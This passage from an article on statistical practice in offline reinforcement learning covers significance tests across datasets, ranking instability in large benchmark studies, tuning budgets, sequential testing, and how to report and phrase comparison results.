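Testing whether a method tends to be better across datasets takes fewer runs. *Time for a change* (2016) describes the usual procedure, which is to calculate one average difference per dataset and then test those differences. It recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test as the conventional choice for the second step. The test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks that favour each method. MOOSE's two leads over WSBC rank second and fifteenth, for a total of 17 out of a possible 136.

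| Test of WSBC against MOOSE | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 14 wins, 2 losses | 0.004 |
| Wilcoxon test | ranks of 119 against 17 | 0.006 |
| Paired t-test | mean lead 4.5 ± 34 | 0.78 |

The t-test concerns the mean, which two datasets dominate, while the Wilcoxon and sign tests mainly reflect how consistently WSBC leads. *Cost-Sensitive Stacking* (2023) notes that the Wilcoxon test is usually more powerful than the sign test. Here the Wilcoxon p-value is slightly higher because MOOSE has the second-largest lead. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) attributes many problems with tests like the t-test to having 20 datasets or fewer. The main difficulty here is that two leads are far larger than the rest, and more datasets would help only if such large leads stayed rare.

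All three tests also assume that the differences are independent, as *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (2025) states for the Wilcoxon test. The Industrial Benchmark datasets violate this assumption because they share one simulator and only three behaviour policies. If WSBC's way of limiting the policy suits the mediocre controller, WSBC will probably do better on several of the mediocre datasets, and those wins will partly repeat the same information.

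WSBC has a positive median lead for each of the three behaviour policies. Counting each policy once gives three wins out of three and a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The 14 wins are decent evidence that WSBC usually does better on these datasets. They are much weaker evidence about a new behaviour policy, and they count as only one observation for predicting how the methods would compare on a new plant.

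The robot datasets of D4RL have the same structure. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses nine datasets from just three robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Its method trains a chain of policies. The first stays near the recorded actions, and each later one stays near the policy before it. With settings that allow large departures from the data, a chain of four policies scored 8.3 points higher than a chain of three. The 95% interval, 2.9 to 14.3, came from a bootstrap that resampled the nine datasets as if they were independent.

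Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the nine datasets fall into three families. The formula for correlated checkpoints also applies here. If the effects on two datasets from the same robot have a correlation of 0.5, the nine datasets carry as much information as 9/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 4.5 independent ones, and the standard error should be 1.4 times as large.

Another of their checks treats each robot as one observation. They held out each robot in turn, chose each method's best setting on the other two, and tested it on the one held out. The chain of four beat TD3+BC by 17.1 points on Hopper and 2.8 on Walker2d, but lost by 8.9 on HalfCheetah. The average gain is 3.7 points, with a t interval across the three robots from about −29 to 36.

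An average near zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Choi and colleagues compared their chain with a version in which all the later policies stay near the first one. The average difference was −0.73 points, with an interval of −10.6 to 8.1, but the difference on individual datasets ranged from 24.9 points in favour of the original chain on Hopper-medium to 32.8 points against it on HalfCheetah-expert.

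The meaning of a bootstrap interval depends on what was resampled. Agarwal and colleagues keep the tasks fixed and resample the runs within each task, so their intervals apply to new seeds on the same tasks. Choi and colleagues average the seeds and resample the datasets, so their intervals apply to new datasets if the existing ones are independent draws. A claim about new kinds of environment would require resampling whole environment families, and three are too few.

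### What 160,000 policies show

JumpStart, a study by Omi and colleagues, has enough runs to separate these explanations much better. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms, using almost a million GPU hours. The datasets comprised 57 with continuous actions and 57 from Atari games, and they ran only five of the algorithms on the Atari datasets. Most combinations of algorithm and dataset had about 200 hyperparameter settings, and the score for each combination is the average over the best quarter of those settings.

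No algorithm was best everywhere:

| Collection | Datasets analysed | Highest IQM |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | ACT |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 3 | ACT |
| PointMaze (moving point in a maze) | 8 | BCQ |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 12 | DT |
| MuJoCo (simulated robots and balancing tasks) | 28 | IQL |
| Atari | 52 | BCP |

ACT, which imitates short sequences of recorded actions, came first over all the continuous-control datasets combined. DT predicts actions from the recent past and a desired return, and BCP imitates the better episodes. Some rankings changed sharply between datasets. BCQ led on PointMaze, but its IQM on Atari was 0.05, while the other four algorithms scored between 0.84 and 0.99. CQL was last on continuous control and third of five on Atari.

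Some of these leads mean much more than others. On AntMaze, ACT had an IQM of 0.88 and IQL 0.57. On the MuJoCo datasets, seven algorithms had an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035, with 95% intervals of about ±0.03 to ±0.05, so their order is close to arbitrary. The MuJoCo datasets also show why a plain mean would be misleading. On one pole-balancing dataset, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC all scored 11.13 because the recorded policy was so poor, while ACT scored 1.50. That dataset alone would put BCQ 0.17 ahead of ACT in the mean of all 57.

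The clearest crossover is in a task where a robot hand opens a door. One dataset came from human operators. Another, called "cloned", mixes recorded demonstrations with the actions of a policy that imitated them:

| Door data | DT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 1.229 ± 0.065 | 0.060 ± 0.021 |
| Human | 0.041 ± 0.010 | 0.521 ± 0.067 |

The ± is half the width of a 95% interval over the best settings. Luck can't plausibly explain a reversal this large. Poor tuning is also an unlikely cause, because both algorithms had a thorough search over settings. Even with the same task and robot, the right choice of algorithm depends on who or what produced the data.

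#### Do rankings transfer between data sources?

Omi and colleagues grouped the continuous-control datasets by source and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of algorithms in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. When algorithms were ranked by optimality gap, τ between sources ranged from −0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.16. With ten algorithms and no ties, that average means two sources ordered about 58% of the 45 pairs of algorithms the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance.

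Much of the disagreement comes from small groups, since four of the five sources have only four to eight datasets. Random groups of the same sizes had an average τ of about 0.26, or 63% agreement. Changing the source therefore reduces agreement by about two more pairs out of 45.

The comparison also confounds data source with task, because all eight scripted datasets are from PointMaze and all six datasets that combine a planner with a learned controller are from AntMaze. When the ranking changes between them, the cause could be the data source, the robot or the reward. The robot-hand tasks are better evidence for an effect of the source, because each has human, cloned and expert data.

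#### A different winner from fewer datasets

To see how much a ranking depends on the choice of datasets, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each of four sizes from the 57 continuous-control datasets. They counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both the IQM and the optimality gap:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
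| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. Searching the random subsets also turned up a subset of 12 datasets on which ACT was clearly first, a subset of ten on which DT was, and a subset of 12 on which BCQ was. The original DT paper used 12 combinations of environment and data for its continuous-control tests, so a benchmark of normal size could favour any of the three methods.

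These percentages probably understate the problem, because each subset is compared with a full set that includes it. If σ is the SD of the difference between two algorithms across datasets, the average difference over 20 of the 57 datasets typically differs from the full average by σ√(1/20 − 1/57) = 0.18σ. For 20 new datasets of the same kind, the typical gap would be σ√(1/20 + 1/57) = 0.26σ. The datasets are also related to one another. For example, the three Hopper datasets come from checkpoints of a single training run, after 1, 4 and 25 million steps, and the 57 datasets cover only 30 environment families.

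When several algorithms have nearly the same average, a change in which one ranks first hardly affects performance.

#### Tuning against seeds

Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied between hyperparameter settings with how much they varied between five seeds with one good setting. Variation between settings was larger in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings. Among the best quarter of settings, variation between settings was comparable to variation between seeds.

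A few arbitrary settings can distort a comparison much more than a few unlucky seeds. Once a search has found the range of good settings, settings and seeds matter about equally. Most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. The team also ran the algorithms' original code on 49 datasets with recommended or similar settings. On those datasets, BCQ was ahead of IQL with these settings, but IQL was ahead after full tuning.

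Algorithm rankings are also unstable in anomaly detection. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) compared seven algorithms and found that the best and worst differed by only 1.51 places in average rank. Hyperparameter choice was a substantial source of instability. Adding datasets made the ranking more stable up to a point, after which other sources of variation dominated.

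#### How far does JumpStart apply?

The tuned scores depend on testing about 200 policies in the target environment, which an offline practitioner can't do. Omi and colleagues also derived fixed default settings from other environments. On 25 held-out environments, these defaults reached an IQM of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a software library's existing defaults and 0.93 for full tuning. Someone without a simulator could expect a score closer to 0.70 than to 0.93, and the algorithms might rank differently with these defaults.

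The study also provides little evidence about the worst runs. Its main scores average the best quarter of settings, and it reports the IQM and the optimality gap but no low percentile across seeds. It searched over one to four critics for the value-based methods, so the results do not cover the large ensembles of SAC-N or MSG. It also omits MOOSE and WSBC. None of the ten algorithms dominated, which makes it doubtful that another will dominate everywhere, but this result does not show whether ensembles make failures rarer.

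An interaction is most useful to a practitioner who can predict it from the dataset. Omi and colleagues trained a recommender to do this from features such as the data source, the length of episodes and the spread of returns, and tested it on unseen environment families. Its three suggestions included the best algorithm for 63% of the datasets, compared with 47% for suggesting the three best algorithms overall. The best of its three suggestions fell short of the true winner by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.09 for the overall top three. On this scale, 1 is the gap between a random policy and the dataset's average.

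The 95% interval for that improvement is 0.01 to 0.13, so the dataset's features seem to help. But these figures apply only if someone can try all three suggestions and keep the best. An engineer who can deploy only one policy has to choose among them without testing them.

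## How should a small comparison be planned and reported?

A researcher who decides what to report after seeing the scores will tend to pick whatever favours the new method, even without meaning to. A short plan written before training prevents most of this. For a comparison of an ensemble method, A, with a simpler one, B, it might read:

> The claim is that A has a higher mean return than B on the data from plant 1. A gap below 3 points would not justify A's longer training. A run's score is the average return of its final checkpoint over 100 test episodes. Each method gets 60 tuning runs within the ranges listed below, then 40 new runs with the chosen settings.

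The plan has to name the primary measure because that determines how many runs the study needs. If single runs have an SD of 5 points and scores are normal, 40 runs of each method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.2 points between the means. For the same chance of detecting a difference between tenth percentiles, the difference has to be about 5.4 points. Someone who will deploy a single policy may care more about the percentile, and must do more runs or accept that the study will detect only large differences. As Verma points out, the SD in this calculation has to be that of one configuration's scores across seeds. An SD across test episodes or hyperparameter settings would give the wrong number of runs.

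### Dividing a fixed budget

If a team has compute for 100 training runs per method and wants to make a claim about one dataset, a reasonable split is 40 runs to try 40 settings, 20 runs to retest the best four settings on five new seeds each, and 40 runs for the final comparison. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 tuning trials as a practical compromise, since settings usually matter more than seeds until the search has found a good range.

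The retest reduces the risk of picking a setting that scored well by luck. With one run each, the best of 40 equally good settings would score on average 2.2 standard deviations above its true mean. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends at least five tuning seeds to avoid this. Its checklist also includes listing the tuning seeds and reporting results only from separate test seeds. Omi and colleagues chose the setting at the 95th percentile of each search instead of the best one before training five seeds, which also makes a lucky pick less likely.

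Tuning on too few seeds can change how algorithms rank. When *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used three seeds to choose hyperparameters, only about 40% of experiments ranked the algorithms correctly. The largest source of error was misordering Q-learning and ESARSA, which remained indistinguishable in a related test with 100 seeds per setting. Reversing a near-tie does little harm, so the 40% figure may overstate the problem.

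For a claim about a suite, tuning on every dataset would use up the budget. The team could instead spend 40 runs per method on a few development datasets, keep the chosen settings fixed, and spread the other 60 runs over the test datasets. Let the true lead vary between datasets with an SD of τ. With M datasets and n runs per method on each,

variance of the average lead = τ²/M + 2σ²/(M × n).

Since M × n is always 60 here, the last term is fixed, and only more datasets can reduce the variance. If τ = σ, the options are:

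| Datasets | Runs per method on each | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.61σ |
| 6 | 10 | 0.45σ |
| 12 | 5 | 0.34σ |
| 30 | 2 | 0.26σ |

These figures assume independent datasets, so 30 datasets from one simulator would provide much less information than the last row implies. Two runs per dataset are also too few to support a claim about any single dataset, although the team can still count failures over all 60 runs.

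### Counting the cost of choosing a policy

Tuning this way means testing dozens of policies in the target environment, but an engineer with a real plant may be able to test only one or two. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) proposed that papers show how results depend on the online evaluation budget, which is the number of trained policies that someone can run in the real environment before keeping the best.

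One hyperparameter search provides all the numbers. If three policies score 40, 70 and 80, a budget of one gives an expected score of 63.3, which is the plain mean. With a budget of two, the three possible pairs have best scores of 70, 80 and 80, for an average of 76.7. A budget of three gives 80. (The paper's formula allows repeat draws, which would give 72.2 for a budget of two, but its table of results for Hopper fits draws without repeats.) Two rows of that table are:

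| Policies tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

Behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, leads at small evaluation budgets, and CQL is well ahead at large ones. But the two differ by only 21 points at a budget of one, and behavioural cloning had three settings while CQL had 30. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov corrected for this imbalance in their own experiments, which included the Industrial Benchmark, by giving every algorithm an equal search. Behavioural cloning was still competitive with CQL and TD3+BC at small budgets.

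They acknowledge that the approach is poorly suited to risk-sensitive applications, because it measures the best result someone can expect. An operator who fears a bad policy could use the same search scores to calculate a low percentile instead of the mean for a budget of one.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also averaged 100 test episodes per policy, so choosing the best of the tested policies was nearly free of error. Jackson and colleagues made the accounting stricter in 2025 by counting single test episodes. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same on every dataset. Their protocol works as follows:

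1. Draw 20 settings from the method's range and train one policy with each, using random seeds.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random and simulate the selection. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses a policy to test, favouring those with high average returns or few tests so far, and receives one stored return.
4. After each test, find the policy that currently looks best and record its true average return.
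5. Repeat the simulation 500 times and plot the average result against the number of test episodes.

The left end of the curve shows what an operator can expect with very little testing, and the right end approaches the kind of score most papers report. The 20 policies differ in both settings and seeds, so the curve reflects luck in both. ReBRAC came first at some budget on five of the nine datasets, and IQL did so on four.

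The 95% intervals around these curves come from 500 simulations that all reuse the same 20 policies, so they don't show how another 20 policies would perform.

### Adding runs only where the order is unclear

A fixed number of runs is too many when two algorithms differ greatly and too few when they are close. Checking the results after every few runs and stopping at the first significant difference would save computing time, but five checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Sequential tests correct for the repeated checks.

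*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to training runs. Each algorithm gets a first batch of, say, five runs. A relabelling test, like the exact test described earlier, then compares each pair of algorithms. Pairs with a significant gap count as decided, and the algorithms in the remaining pairs get more batches, up to a set maximum.

Each check can use only part of the 5% error allowance. With six batches, the first check can use 0.83%, just above 0.79%, the smallest p-value possible with five runs against five. After the first batch, the test can therefore find a significant difference only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other.

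On the HalfCheetah runs of SAC and TD3 collected by Colas and colleagues, AdaStop reached 82% power with an average of about 12 runs per algorithm. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for 80% power, so the saving was modest. It was larger when the gap was clear, and five runs each were enough to separate SAC from three other online algorithms on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the comparison between SAC and one of those three, PPO, was still undecided after the maximum of 30 runs each. Mathieu and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally, but failing to find a difference does not establish that.

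AdaStop limits the family-wise error, the chance of finding at least one false difference among all the pairs. This guarantee is strict only when the algorithms have identical score distributions. If only their means are equal, it holds approximately and requires large samples. In one simulation with equal means, one algorithm did far better than usual in 10% of its runs, and the false positive rate reached about 20% instead of 5%. By symmetry, an algorithm that fails badly in 10% of its runs would cause the same problem, and such failures are the main worry in offline learning.

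*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) samples test episodes instead. It aims to rank trained robot policies in as few trials as possible, while limiting the chance of any wrong ordering no matter when the tester stops. It splits this error allowance among the pairs of policies. Once a pair is settled, its share goes to the remaining pairs, which makes them easier to decide. With four policies, this took about half as many trials as a simple correction without reallocation. In one simulation with five policies, the saving was only 6%.

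AnyRank's guarantee applies only to the particular policies tested, and it assumes independent trials under the same range of conditions. If each policy came from one run of a different algorithm, the test could show which policy to deploy but not which algorithm is better.

### When should a report decline to rank?

Both tests can end with an incomplete order, which is often the right result. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, AnyRank placed five above the sixth and the sixth above the seventh, but left the top five unordered. Bradley–Terry models, which estimate a strength for each policy from pairwise preferences, always gave a complete order, but their order of the same top five changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. A reader who sees a complete ranking will assume that first place is better than fifth, even when the data can't separate them.

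Sometimes extra seeds can't settle how algorithms rank because the dataset lacks the necessary information. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated treatment task built from hospital records. Doctors rarely gave some treatments to patients in some conditions, so the benchmark relies on assumed outcomes for them. The default rule gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones, while under an alternative rule the patient dies. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78% under the default rule, about the same as the clinicians, and 1% under the alternative.

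Alif and colleagues therefore give each policy an interval between these two values, where the upper end assumes that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. They rank one policy above another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. To see how often this ranking is wrong, they built similar benchmarks from a sepsis simulator with known dynamics.

With 2,000 simulated hospital episodes, the intervals gave a ranking for 72.5% of pairs, but 23.2% of those rankings were wrong. The main cause was that the benchmark estimated even the effects of common treatments from limited records. Alif and colleagues resampled the episodes ten times, re-estimated the dynamics each time and widened the intervals accordingly. The wider intervals gave a ranking for only 22.7% of pairs, but the share of wrong rankings fell to 5.4%.

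Per 100 pairs, using the wider intervals avoided about 16 wrong rankings but also lost about 34 correct ones. That is probably worthwhile when a wrong choice could harm patients, but not when deciding which algorithm to study next. A stricter method with guaranteed 95% coverage ranked no pairs. These results don't measure seed variance, because the policies stayed fixed and only the hospital episodes changed.

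### What to report

The most useful addition to a results table is the score of every run. Readers can use the scores to calculate another percentile or apply another test. AdaStop, for example, also works on scores that someone else has already collected. For the two algorithms used as an example earlier, a full report might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Every run's score | A: 62, 66, 70, 71, 76; B: 55, 59, 63, 64, 69 |
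| Failures, by a threshold set in advance | runs below the behaviour policy's return of 45: none of 5 for A, none of 5 for B |
| Seed numbers | tuning 0–5; reported runs 100–104 |
| Meaning of ± | SD across five runs |
| Pairing | unpaired; A leads by 7, with a 95% t interval of −0.7 to 14.7 |
| Checkpoint and testing | final policy after 500,000 updates; 100 episodes |
| Tuning | 40 settings and 60 runs per method; equal ranges for shared hyperparameters |
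| Policies tested in the target environment before the reported runs | 60 per method |

A run that crashes or diverges should count as a failure. Leaving it out, or replacing it with a run on a new seed, makes the algorithm look more reliable than it is.

### Three claims rewritten

"State of the art" usually means that a method had the highest average in one table. Jackson and colleagues similarly claim that their two new algorithms "substantially outperform established baselines". For one of them, TD3-AWR, which combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL, a more accurate sentence would be "On nine D4RL datasets, TD3-AWR was ahead of ReBRAC at every test budget on six and behind at every budget on one, and neither was ahead at every budget on the other two." Six wins and one loss give a two-sided p-value of 0.125 in a sign test, which is too weak to support the stronger claim against ReBRAC.

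"More robust" is too vague unless the sentence names what varied. The results for the diffusion policy with 64 critics support a more specific claim: "On four AntMaze tasks with five seeds each, increasing the number of critics from one to 64 raised the mean on every task and reduced the typical SD between seeds from 15.8 to 2.3." These results don't support a claim about new datasets, noisy sensors or a checkpoint chosen without a simulator.

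"Significantly better on 9 of 16 datasets" could describe two very different results. The method may only have had the higher mean on nine datasets and the lower mean on seven. A sign test then gives p = 0.80, and the paper should report that the results do not show which method is better across these datasets. Alternatively, nine separate tests may have given p-values below 0.05. That is far more than chance would normally produce, so the method probably does have a real advantage on some of the datasets. The paper should then report how many results remain significant after correction, without implying that the methods are equal elsewhere, as in "A was significantly better on three of 16 datasets after Holm correction. The order on the other 13 is uncertain, and all 16 come from one simulator."

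### What if more seeds are unaffordable?

Mathieu and colleagues found that, of the 18 papers from a major 2022 conference that used the MuJoCo robot tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. The usual defence of so few runs is computing time, but this has become a weaker argument for simulated tasks of this size. On one graphics processor, the code released by Jackson and colleagues trains TD3+BC for a million updates in 3.1 minutes and EDAC, which uses an ensemble of critics, in 20.8 minutes. Twenty runs take about one hour for TD3+BC and seven for EDAC. In CORL, an older library, 20 runs of EDAC would take about 38 hours. With the faster code, the plan above, with 100 runs of each method, would take about 40 hours for both algorithms together.

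The objection is much stronger for physical robots and very large models. *Position* concludes that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment. As an alternative to ranking, it suggests experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves. For instance, a team could test whether removing an ensemble raises the value estimates of untried actions. That effect may be large enough to show in a few runs.

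Comparing fewer methods also helps. Splitting 30 runs between two methods instead of six raises the number of runs per method from five to 15, and the chance of detecting a one-SD gap between any given pair from 28% to 75%. A team limited to five runs per method can still publish all the scores without ranking the methods. If another team later follows the same protocol with five new seeds, the combined results will have ten runs per method.
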